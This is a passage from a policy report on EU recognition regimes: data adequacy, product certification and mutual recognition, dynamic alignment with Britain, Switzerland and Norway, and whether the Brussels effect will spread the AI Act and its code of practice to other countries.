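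The point about contractual clauses is sound but limited. The reply about the FTC is weaker, because EU law requires the supervisor to be independent as well as active, and a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will is hard to call independent. The Court of Justice may still decide that other safeguards make up for this. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November. Congress had not weakened any privacy law in the meantime. The doubt about US adequacy comes from a ruling on the president's powers, so constitutional changes that have little to do with data can make a country's adequacy uncertain.

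### How adequacy shaped Britain's data reform

The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on Britain on 28 June 2021, one for general transfers under the GDPR and one for data that police and prosecutors exchange. British law then closely matched the EU's, but the Commission expected it to change, so it set both decisions to expire after four years. It also excluded data for immigration control from the general decision, because the Court of Appeal in London had just found that Britain's immigration exemption, which let officials restrict people's data rights, lacked the necessary safeguards.

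The British government intended to diverge from EU data protection law. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have made the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consider the Secretary of State's opinion when using its powers. This affected the regulator's independence, a central element of the adequacy test. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. On 23 October 2024, the new Labour government introduced a narrower bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, without that requirement.

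In the same month, the House of Lords European Affairs Committee told ministers that their immediate priority in data protection should be to secure renewal. Mc Cullagh, in *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed*, reports that the committee wanted data policies aimed at keeping adequacy, and that the government endorsed its analysis. The bill became law on 19 June 2025, eight days before the decisions were due to expire. On 24 June the Commission extended them to 27 December because it wanted to assess a "stable legal framework" rather than a bill that Parliament might still amend.

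It is hard to say how much of the retreat came from the EU, because the government changed and Labour might have wanted a smaller reform anyway. Still, ministers said that keeping adequacy was a priority, and Parliament's main inquiry into the subject treated it as a limit on what they could change. Of Britain's arrangements with the EU since Brexit, adequacy is the clearest example of the bloc constraining a law that it neither drafted nor voted on.

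Adequacy still leaves the government some room to loosen its rules on automated decisions that British companies make about their own customers or staff. Before the Act, British law generally prohibited letting software alone make decisions with serious effects on a person. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer may let software sift job applicants using other data if it informs them, lets them challenge the outcome and gives them access to a human reviewer. The Commission accepted this because the new safeguards apply to all such decisions. It also reasoned that a company in the EU would usually make any automated decision based on data collected there, and would have to follow the GDPR.

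The Board supported renewal in general but wanted the Commission to explain or monitor many of the changes.

| Subject | Change in the 2025 Act | The Board's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' powers | Ministers can alter parts of the regime by secondary legislation | Further divergence with less scrutiny by Parliament |
| Transfers to other countries | Protection there must be "not materially lower" than in Britain | The listed factors omit government access to data and the regulator's independence |
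| Automated decisions | The general prohibition now covers mainly sensitive data | Nobody has tested the new approach, and ministers can define "meaningful human involvement" |
| The regulator | A board replaces the single commissioner and must consider innovation and competition | Appointments and dismissals need closer study, and the new aims could outweigh data protection |
| Requests to see one's data | Organisations need only make "reasonable and proportionate" searches | Organisations might read the phrase differently and give people less |

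The Board used some of its strongest language about surveillance. British ministers can order a company to develop the ability to remove encryption, and the Board called such orders a "direct threat" to the confidentiality of communications. It also questioned a 2024 law that lets the head of an intelligence agency authorise the use of some large personal datasets without the usual warrant, if people have little expectation of privacy in the data. The Commission still renewed both decisions after the member states voted in favour, and it will monitor several of the Board's concerns.

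The renewed decisions run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, and now cover immigration data, which the EU had previously excluded. British judges found the UK's immigration exemption unlawful again in December 2023, so ministers had to add safeguards a second time. The EU's exclusion gave ministers an additional reason to change the law, but the court ruling already required them to do so.

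Adequacy also limits Britain's dealings with other countries, because EU data sent to Britain could be passed on to a country with weaker protection. In 2023 Britain became an associate member of the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, a scheme for certifying companies' privacy practices that the United States promotes. The European Commission considers the scheme's protection insufficient and warned that Britain would undermine its own protection if it accepted the certificates as a basis for transfers. Since 2021 Britain has approved transfers to South Korea and to American companies in the Data Privacy Framework, both of which the EU had already approved. If the EU's Court of Justice struck down the American framework, Britain would probably have to either end its own version or explain to the Commission why EU data could still reach the United States through Britain.

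The European Convention on Human Rights is another limit. The Commission called Britain's continued membership a particularly important element of its assessment, so a future government that left the convention could put the adequacy decisions at risk even if it did not change data law.

### Supplementary rules in Japan and mutual recognition with Brazil

Japan left its general data protection law unchanged, but its data protection commission issued binding supplementary rules for companies that receive personal data from the EU. These companies must, for example, treat information about a person's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, which Japanese law did not otherwise require at the time. The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Japan in January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU's protection on the same day. The supplementary rules gave Europeans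 stronger rights over their data in Japan than Japanese people had.

The supplementary rules also restrict onward transfers, which may conflict with Japan's other commitments. Vink (2023), in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade*, argues that Japan had already promised free data flows in trade agreements outside the EU, and that those agreements would probably take precedence. Another country could then sue Japan under trade law for blocking transfers to a place with weaker privacy rules, such as the United States. So far this is a legal argument about what could happen, but it shows why a middle power should check its existing trade agreements before giving a bloc guarantees about how it will deal with other countries.

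Brazil reached adequacy through a general data protection law, passed in 2018, that resembles the GDPR in structure and in many of its rights, and it set up a national authority to enforce that law. The Commission published its draft decision in September 2025, and the EU and Brazil recognised each other's protection in January 2026. Legislating for everyone took more work than Japan's method, but it also benefits Brazil's own citizens. Brazil and Japan both obtained recognition as part of an exchange, whereas Britain had little left to offer because it had let data flow freely to the EU from the start.

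### What adequacy is worth

Economists have used gravity models to estimate how much adequacy decisions increase trade. These models predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading, such as distance or the lack of a trade agreement, so researchers can check whether countries with an adequacy decision trade more than predicted. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) found in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* that adequacy raises digital trade between the EU and the approved country by 7 to 9 percent compared with non-digital trade. Approved countries also trade more digital services with one another, but only if the group includes the United States.

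*Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the increase at 6 to 14 percent, equivalent to a fall in trade costs of up to 9 percent, and attributed most of it to the EU's adequacy decision for the United States. An estimate that comes largely from the world's biggest exporter of digital services is a poor forecast for Chile or Kenya. The later version also found that the effect varies considerably among approved countries.

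The effect of adequacy is also hard to separate from other things that bring countries closer together. Japan's decision took effect nine days before its trade agreement with the EU. The study controls for trade agreements, but the EU tends to assess countries with which it already has growing ties, and a model can't remove that influence completely. The 14 decisions in the study date from 2000 to 2020, so they don't include Britain's. Britain would in any case show the effect of losing adequacy, and companies that have built their systems around free transfers may lose more than newcomers gain.

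Estimates for Britain are older and cruder. In 2020 the New Economics Foundation, a London think tank, and University College London put the cost to British firms of having no adequacy decision at between £1 billion and £1.6 billion. They multiplied the average cost of extra contracts and legal advice, from about £3,000 for the smallest firms to more than £160,000 for large ones, by the number of firms affected. The result depends heavily on those averages, which came largely from interviews, and leaves out lost trade and investment. The government's assessment of its planned reform estimated that having no adequacy decision would lead to a few hundred million pounds in one-off contract costs and a similar amount in lost exports each year.

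Even the highest of these figures was less than a tenth of one percent of British output in 2020, which seems a modest cost for the freedom to rewrite a major law. But losing adequacy would have imposed that cost on many firms, hospitals and police forces on a known date, while the gains from a bolder reform were uncertain and would have come slowly. This helps to explain why the expiry date had so much influence over British ministers.

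### Whether AI rules could have an adequacy test

The adequacy test has features that would suit AI law. It judges results and does not require a country to copy EU law, so a country could rely on existing regulators or different statutes. The Commission also looks at what the authorities do in practice. When it assessed Britain, it counted about 40,000 complaints a year and 12 fines since 2021, and it could ask similar questions about an AI regulator.

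The pace of change is a serious obstacle to similar assessments for AI. Morita-Jaeger, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *A data and digital trade policy for the UK*, note that AI systems can become outdated within months, while regulatory approval can take years. The Commission would not finish assessing Britain's data law until Parliament had stopped changing it, even though that law rests on concepts that go back to the 1990s. An AI assessment would have to compare two sets of rules that were both still changing. By a four-year review, the models covered by the original assessment would be long out of use.

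An AI adequacy decision would also need a different legal effect. Data law forbids exports unless some condition allows them, so the Commission can lift the restriction for a whole country. The AI Act already admits foreign systems that meet its requirements, so an AI decision would help exporters only if it excused them from some of the EU's own checks, which demands more trust in the foreign regulator. Courts would also have less basis for reviewing the Commission's decision, because the Charter contains a right to data protection but no right to well-tested AI models. Judges could apply existing rights where AI affects privacy or leads to discrimination. On the dangers of frontier models, the Commission would have discretion closer to what it has in finance.

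A narrower test looks more workable, because regulatory institutions change much more slowly than AI models. The Commission could assess whether a country has an independent regulator that can demand information from developers, test their models and punish violations, and leave the technical limits to be updated separately. It could also follow the American framework and recognise individual companies that accept binding duties, which would help a good developer in a country with no AI law. But those commitments are only as reliable as the body that enforces them, and enforcement under the American framework is now in doubt.

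The British record suggests what a middle power would owe in return for EU recognition. Under data law, a recognised country must ensure that EU data does not pass through it to a country with weaker protection. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against approving models that then enter the European market based on American or Chinese tests the EU considers too weak. EU recognition could therefore limit what a government could offer the United States in a testing agreement.

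## Product rules: certification, mutual recognition and following EU law as it changes

The AI Act has a procedure for foreign certification bodies, which the EU copied from its product laws, but it offers foreign countries neither equivalence nor adequacy. High-risk AI systems enter the EU market in much the same way as lifts, toys and medical devices. The maker shows that the product meets EU requirements and attaches the CE mark. The EU has signed treaties on such products with some countries, refused them to others and let parts of one lapse. That record is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI.

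### From legal requirement to CE mark

EU product laws set broad requirements and leave most of the technical detail to standards. Article 17 of the AI Act, for instance, obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what they sell. A company would struggle to work out from the Article alone how much testing or record-keeping is enough. The route from that requirement to a product on sale has five steps:

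1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write a standard. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI.
2. Experts draft the text in a committee, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
3. Commission officials check the text against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and if it matches they have a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a product that meets it has a legal presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers.
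4. The provider carries out the conformity assessment, either alone or with a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the work.
5. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and puts the system on the market. A substantial change to the system later means a new assessment.

Standards are voluntary. A provider can prove compliance in other ways, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, expects that to be more complex and expensive.

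Outside bodies have a smaller role in certifying AI than in certifying lifts. The EU AI Act lets providers assess themselves for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. One must also assess AI inside products whose own laws already require it, as with many medical devices. General-purpose models carry no CE mark, though their developers can follow a code of practice.

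### The AI standards are late

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the AI standards, which were due by August 2025. That October, the two organisations adopted emergency measures to have the most important ones ready by the end of 2026, and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

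The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, sets out the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It covers governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

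JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July and was still writing 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Several of the published documents are technical reports, which give no presumption of compliance. The standards on risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight and cybersecurity, which cover the harder duties, were all still drafts. A company can use EN 18286 to show that it has procedures for testing its hiring software, but there was no finished European standard for measuring and managing bias in that software.

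Outsiders know little about who writes the drafts. The Commission told a complainant that it could not make the committee's minutes public because of data protection and copyright. On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). But CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers that trade unions and consumer groups observe in the main committee, work as full experts in its working groups and can attach an opinion to a draft for all voters to see.

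British experts can also help draft the technical rules of the AI Act, because BSI stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. BSI published EN 18286 as a British standard on 23 July, according to its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). But under a 2022 EU law, only the standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area (EEA) states may take the final decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, so Britain has no vote on adopting them.

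The international equivalent of JTC 21 is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations, in which the United States, China and a middle power each have one vote. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, for which companies can already get certificates. JTC 21 adopts some of these international texts, but the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that it declined that year to develop two of the Act's key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. A Japanese company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find EN 18286 easier to meet, but the certificate gives it no presumption of compliance in the EU. A middle power that sends its best experts to the ISO/IEC committee therefore gets an equal vote on standards that may not count towards compliance in Europe.

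### What a mutual recognition agreement accepts

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side normally accepts the other's testing but not its rules. The EU's agreement with Japan, for example, lets a Japanese body certify that a radio meets EU requirements and a European body certify that one meets Japanese requirements. The exporter avoids having the product tested abroad but still has to build it to the foreign specification. The EU also has agreements with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, among others, each covering named types of product.

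Article 39 would extend this model to AI. A certification body from a country with an agreement would have to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and technical competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The existing agreements predate the Act, so the two sides would have to extend them.

Software companies would gain little from permission to use a Canadian certification body. A Canadian company that sells hiring software to French employers assesses the software itself, so it would save nothing. The makers of AI-equipped medical scanners or face recognition systems would benefit more. Developers of general-purpose models would not benefit, since no outside body certifies their models.

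Countries also need the EU's consent, and having similar rules does not guarantee it. Before the May 2025 summit, the EU rejected a British proposal to let each side's certification bodies issue the other's marks. Barnard and colleagues suggest that the Commission saw little benefit in making it easier for British manufacturers to compete. Reland (2026) reports in *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker* that less than a year later, member states authorised talks on an agreement with South Korea, even though Britain, unlike South Korea, had applied EU product rules until 2020. Similarly, the EU accepts American and Australian batch tests of medicines but not British ones, although Britain still accepts the EU's.

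### Switzerland and medical devices

Switzerland's 1999 mutual recognition agreement with the EU goes further than most and covers about 20 kinds of product. For most of them, the two sides treat their rules as equivalent, so a single assessment is valid in both markets. This works only while the rules match and the two sides keep the agreement up to date.

A stricter EU regulation on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had rewritten its own law to match, but the Commission refused to update the mutual recognition agreement without progress on the framework treaty. It had already set the same condition for recognising Swiss stock exchanges. The Swiss government broke off the treaty talks on the day the regulation took effect, and recognition for medical devices lapsed at once.

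Swiss manufacturers now had to appoint a representative in the EU and relabel their products. The EU stopped accepting certificates from Switzerland's own notified body, so the manufacturers that had used it needed another. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated the cost at about 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year afterwards. That was only a percent or two of the sector's exports to the EU, but it falls most heavily on small companies with no subsidiary there.

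Switzerland in turn required EU manufacturers to appoint Swiss representatives, and hospitals feared that smaller suppliers would stop serving a market of nine million people. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to admit devices approved under non-European rules, such as American ones. This would give hospitals more choice but would not help Swiss exporters.

The Swiss case is a warning for AI because Switzerland lost recognition even though it had kept its rules aligned with the EU's. The EU changed its own law and then would not sign an update to the agreement. An agreement on AI would need updating much more often, as the remaining standards appear and the Commission revises the list of high-risk uses. Each update would give the EU a chance to attach a condition.

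### Britain's own mark

When Britain left the single market, its certification bodies lost the right to issue CE marks. The government created a British mark, UKCA, with requirements practically the same as the EU's. It planned to stop accepting the CE mark alone on newly marketed goods in January 2022.

British approved bodies could not handle all the approvals needed for the UKCA mark. Barnard and colleagues give the example of heat emitters, such as radiators, for which Britain had one approved body and the EU had eight. The British body would have had to complete 64 years' worth of approvals in seven months. Manufacturers had little reason to apply early. A company with a CE mark could already sell to 450 million people, and the UKCA mark meant paying again to prove the same things for a market about a seventh of that size. If foreign suppliers had decided the UKCA mark wasn't worth the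 money, British shops and factories would have run short of parts and products.

The government postponed the deadline several times. In July 2023 it decided to accept the CE mark indefinitely for most products, and it later did the same for construction products and medical devices. As with financial equivalence, Britain gave the EU access without getting the same in return. A German manufacturer needs nothing extra to sell in Britain, but a British competitor that exports to the EU still needs a CE mark and has to use an EU body where the law requires an outside check.

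Accepting the CE mark also brings EU rules into Britain as they change, because a product that meets the latest EU requirements can go straight on sale there. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the UK pursue dynamic alignment with the EU?* argues that the UK already practises dynamic alignment in this way. Britain has no treaty and no influence over the rules, but its ministers can withdraw acceptance at any time, at least on paper.

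Britain's product rules have fallen behind through passive divergence, in which EU rules change and Britain's do not. The EU has adopted new requirements on chemicals in toys, the repairability of goods, packaging and a common phone charger that Britain has not. A revised EU safety regulation requires foreign sellers to have a contact point in the EU, which costs around €150 a year for each product. Barnard and colleagues say this has made exporting too expensive for many smaller firms. The divergence also leaves British consumers with weaker protection, and manufacturers could sell in Britain goods that no longer qualify for sale in the EU.

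The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers copy new EU product rules. Reland records that they first used the Act in early 2026, once to match EU rules on noise tests for outdoor equipment and once to let Indian bodies certify goods for the British market. Barnard and colleagues doubt that the civil service could follow EU law systematically, because officials in several departments would have to watch for changes, choose which to copy and draft the legislation, with nobody in overall charge. They call voluntary alignment a "high-effort, low-reward strategy", since the EU does not reduce its checks on British goods in return.

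A middle power that wanted its own compulsory AI certificate would face the problems that made UKCA fail, probably in a worse form. Few organisations anywhere know how to test AI systems, and developers would weigh the cost of certification against the size of the market. They could withhold a product more easily than a radiator manufacturer can, since they have no local warehouse or dealers to write off. A national certificate makes more sense where the government is the customer, because it can set the terms of purchase.

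### Northern Ireland and the AI Act

Northern Ireland cannot choose which EU product rules to follow. To keep the Irish border open, the UK and the EU agreed, in what is now called the Windsor Framework, that more than 350 EU acts, most of them on goods, would still apply there. When the EU amends or replaces one of these acts, the new version applies in Northern Ireland automatically. More than 650 EU acts, most of them technical, took effect there in this way in 2023.

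Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can use the "Stormont Brake" to object to a change to an EU law that already applies there. They have to argue that the change would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life, and the UK government then decides whether to suspend it. An entirely new EU act needs the UK's agreement. Before agreeing, the government must usually win a majority in the Assembly that includes both unionists and nationalists. It can skip this vote if the act would not create a new regulatory border with Great Britain, and in 2025 ministers relied on that exception to add new acts. They also declined to use the brake against new rules on chemical labels, and promised instead to look into adopting matching rules in Great Britain.

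The AI Act is a new act, so it applies as a whole in Northern Ireland only if the UK and the EU agree to add it to the Windsor Framework. Whether it even qualifies is debatable, because the framework concerns the movement of goods and much of the Act concerns software and services. Parts of EU law on AI can still apply there automatically. The July 2026 law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also amended the EU's machinery regulation, which replaced a directive on the framework's list. Any AI duties that the EU puts into machinery law should therefore apply to machines sold in Belfast, but not in Liverpool. A Belfast company that sells an AI system in Dublin has to follow the AI Act in any case, like any other foreign provider.

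### Norway and the European Economic Area

Northern Ireland has the most direct form of dynamic alignment, because EU law applies there without any further step. Under other arrangements, the partner signs a treaty with an annex that lists the EU laws in scope. The partner's officials can comment on a new law while the Commission prepares it, which diplomats call "decision-shaping", but the partner has no vote when the EU adopts it. A joint committee then decides whether the law falls within the treaty and, if so, adds it to the annex, and the partner changes its domestic law to match. If the partner refuses, it may lose some of its access.

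Norway and Iceland have been under this system since 1994, and Liechtenstein since 1995, as members of the EEA, which extends the single market to them. They have their own supervisor and court, the EFTA Surveillance Authority and the EFTA Court, so neither the Commission nor the EU's Court of Justice has direct authority over them. They sometimes win small adjustments to EU laws and can delay an unwelcome one for years. The Centre for European Reform says that they value decision-shaping, the chance to influence EU laws before they are adopted, partly because it gives them advance notice of new laws, but it warns against exaggerating its effect.

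The three countries also have a right to refuse new EU laws. The Centre for European Reform says that Norway used it once, in 2011, against a directive on postal services, and that the next government withdrew the veto. Barnard and colleagues say that no country has ever used it. The two accounts may differ on whether a refusal counts if the government abandons it before the EU responds. The three countries have accepted more than thirty years of EU single-market law, and the threat of losing access has settled most disputes. Norway is currently testing that threat by declining to adopt the rest of an EU package of energy laws.

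The EU marked both the AI Act and the amending law of July 2026 as relevant to the EEA. The Act becomes part of EEA law only when the joint committee adds it to the annex, and Norway then has to write it into national law. In June 2025 the Norwegian government opened a consultation on a national AI law for this purpose.

Supervision could be harder than adoption. Under the EEA's usual division of labour, the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models would pass to the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The Authority would then have to assess some of the world's most complicated products for three small countries, or in practice rely on the AI Office's work.

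### The new Swiss agreements

Switzerland has avoided automatic obligations for decades because its existing agreements with the EU require the two sides to negotiate each new law that Switzerland is to adopt. Both found this cumbersome, and the EU is unlikely to offer it to anyone again, according to the Centre for European Reform. A new package, now signed, brings dynamic alignment to the existing market agreements, including the one on product certification, and adds agreements on food safety and electricity.

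If Switzerland and the EU disagree, an arbitration tribunal decides. When the dispute turns on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal must ask the Court of Justice and follow its answer, but the tribunal still decides the case. If Switzerland loses and refuses to comply, the EU may take proportionate countermeasures. In the earlier disputes over stock exchanges and medical devices, the EU could withhold recognition without having to justify the size of the penalty to anyone. The EU also agrees to update the product agreement. In return, Switzerland will pay 350 million francs a year from 2030 towards reducing inequality between European regions, and it keeps free movement of people. The Swiss parliament must approve the package, and voters will almost certainly have to as well.

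Dashwood and Faull (2026), in *UK-EU Cooperation*, expect Britain to follow the Swiss pattern, with separate rules on alignment in each agreement. They conclude that arbitration on this pattern would keep Britain and the EU equals in international law. Critics could fairly reply that the EU writes all the laws Britain would align with, and that the EU's court has the last word on what they mean.

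### Britain's commitments on food, electricity and emissions

At the May 2025 summit, Britain and the EU agreed to work towards dynamic alignment on food and agriculture and on carbon emissions trading, and to explore British membership of the EU's electricity market. Work on food is the most advanced. In March 2026 the British government published a list of 76 EU laws that it intended to adopt, on subjects from pesticides to animal health. It was still seeking exceptions for animal welfare and gene editing, and aimed for the agreement to take effect in 2027. Farm exports to the EU had fallen by 37 percent in five years, according to the National Farmers' Union, so exporters had a strong reason to want fewer border checks.

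The EU has also set out what Britain would pay. For food and emissions trading, Britain would pay only towards the costs of running the arrangements. For electricity, member states want Britain to contribute to the EU's regional development funds, and they say the same would apply to any further agreement that gives Britain access to the single market. Reland expects this to be a major sticking point.

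Ministers need a new law to put any of this into effect. Before the King's Speech of May 2026, Reland expected a bill that would let them bring British law into line with EU law and keep it there. It was unclear whether the power would cover only the three agreed subjects or could later extend to others. It was also unclear when ministers would need an act of Parliament rather than secondary legislation, which MPs seldom debate. Dashwood and Faull note that a new EU law could take effect in Britain as soon as it is added to the treaty's annex, or only after Britain legislates.

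Either method would limit Parliament's freedom. MPs could reject an EU law, but the EU might then withdraw market access, so ministers have a reason to keep such votes rare. Barnard and colleagues argue that MPs would do better to get involved while the EU is still drafting, when objections can change the text. But the House of Commons has abolished the committee that examined EU proposals, and it no longer has the staff and expertise this would take.

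Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia have looser trade agreements, under which they gradually bring their laws closer to the EU's. The EU can reduce its border checks as they make progress and restore them if they undo those changes. Progress has been slow, partly because of weak institutions and the war in Ukraine. The Centre for European Reform thinks Britain could move much faster, and that such a treaty could survive a change of government because either side can reverse a step without ending the agreement.

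Dynamic alignment would bind a smaller state about as tightly for AI as it does for food, but bring less benefit. Food exporters want to avoid veterinary checks, certificates and queues at the port. Software doesn't go through ports, and a provider of hiring software already does its own assessment. The main benefit for such a company would be dealing with one regulator at home instead of also dealing with authorities in the EU, and a treaty would have to grant that expressly. The smaller state would have to adopt each change to the AI Act, including those that the Commission makes by itself.

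The four arrangements that the EU uses compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the EU requires | What access follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The Commission alone | Binding, enforced financial rules that achieve the same results as the EU's; foreign policy also counts | Less duplication for firms and, in a few activities, the right to serve EU clients | The Commission withdraws it or lets it expire |
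| Adequacy | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Protection of personal data "essentially equivalent" to the EU's | Personal data flows freely to the country | The Commission suspends or repeals it, it expires, or the Court of Justice strikes it down |
| Mutual recognition | Both sides, by treaty | Competent certification bodies that test to the importing side's rules | Exporters can have products certified at home but must still meet the other side's rules | Either side terminates it, or it lapses for a product when rules change and the two sides do not update it |
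| Dynamic alignment | Both sides agree the treaty; the EU alone writes the later laws | Adoption of each relevant new law, acceptance of the Court of Justice's reading of EU law and usually payment | Fewer or no border checks, or a place in part of the single market | Either side leaves the treaty, or the EU suspends access after a refusal to adopt a law |

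## Whether access to the EU market pulls AI rules along

Equivalence, adequacy, mutual recognition and dynamic alignment all need the EU's consent. EU rules can also spread without that consent, because a company that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012.

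*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) separates a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU standards everywhere, from a de jure one, in which foreign legislatures copy them. If companies build every AI product to EU standards, people in Chile or Kenya benefit even if their parliaments do nothing. If companies apply those standards only for European customers, a middle power that wants the same protection has to pass its own law and enforce it against developers who need its market much less than they need Europe's.

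Foreign legislatures have copied little of the AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identified Peru as the exception and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Brazil's bill was still in committee this summer, three years after its introduction. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent in AI than in earlier digital services. Whether companies spread the rules abroad themselves is still an open question.

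### Bradford's conditions

Bradford's theory sets five conditions for a de facto effect. The bloc needs a large market, regulators who can enforce its rules and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move out of reach, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to follow them only in that market.

No large American developer has given up the EU market altogether. But the size of that market gives the EU less influence when its companies depend on foreign developers. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites figures from Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy showing that, since 2017, 73 percent of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products, have come from the United States and 15 percent from China. A developer that stays away loses revenue, but European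 companies lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere can use.

Enforcement is a weaker point. The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, judged in 2025 that the office had too few resources for its mandate and that developers might end up leading the effort to put the rules into practice. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) told clients that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to adopt the EU standard worldwide.

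The evidence on the EU's political will is mixed. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI and shelved a proposed AI liability directive, and Csernatoni argues that this turn toward deregulation may weaken its credibility as a rule-maker. But in July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* casts doubt on whether such firmness will last, because foreign governments can make enforcement more damaging to the EU than holding back.

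The condition about mobility holds fairly well. A developer can train its models anywhere, but its European customers stay in Europe, and the AI Act applies to anyone who supplies them. A developer can avoid the Act only by keeping its product out of the EU.

These conditions led to conflicting forecasts before the Act became law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied how EU rules on privacy, product liability and product safety had spread, and tentatively concluded that parts of the proposed AI law would spread too, both through companies and through foreign legislation. They thought a de facto effect was especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. That same year, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler predicted a wide impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

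Few countries have copied the Act, which is consistent with Engler's caution. It is too early to judge the forecast about high-risk systems, because the duties for those systems start to apply only in December 2027. Only the Act's rules on general-purpose models offer much evidence of company behaviour, but both forecasts addressed the Commission's original proposal, which had no separate duties for those models.

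### The model and the paperwork

The most disputed condition for AI is divisibility, Bradford's term for whether a company can comply in one market only. The GDPR gave companies a reason to comply everywhere. To meet its requirements, they rebuilt the systems that collect, store and process personal data, and keeping a second, weaker system for other countries would have cost extra.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI is different. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. European customers get the full set, and others get whatever their own law requires. Running two tiers costs little because the expensive part is building the model, which the developer does only once. Christoph makes an exception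 for frontier models, where rules to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could then influence practice worldwide, but only if it specified its requirements early enough.

Iradukunda had argued the opposite in October 2025. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so in Iradukunda's view the code becomes the global baseline for every developer that signs it.

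The two positions are closer than they look, since the code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, roughly the group that Christoph excepts. The remaining dispute is over how much of the required work changes the model. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model gives useful help with cyberattacks. If it retrains the model to refuse, users in Nairobi and Paris both get the safer version. If it adds a filter that checks requests before they reach the model, it can turn the filter on in only some countries. The developer reports the test to the AI Office, but no EU rule requires it to send the report to the Kenyan government.

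So Iradukunda is probably right about training and Christoph about paperwork. A middle power may get a safer model without any effort of its own but still lack the information to judge how safe it is. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, warns that influence over company policies is not the same as protection.

Even a change that developers make worldwide may not be due to the EU. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push frontier developers towards safer practices. But several of them had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires large developers to publish them. Showing that the EU caused a change would require a measure that a developer adopted because of the code, applied everywhere and had no other reason to take. Neither Christoph's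 argument nor Iradukunda's is based on such a case.

### Who signed, and what stayed out of Europe

The EU's final AI code of practice, published in July 2025, contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright and safety, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Signing is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the AI Act also binds developers who do not sign.

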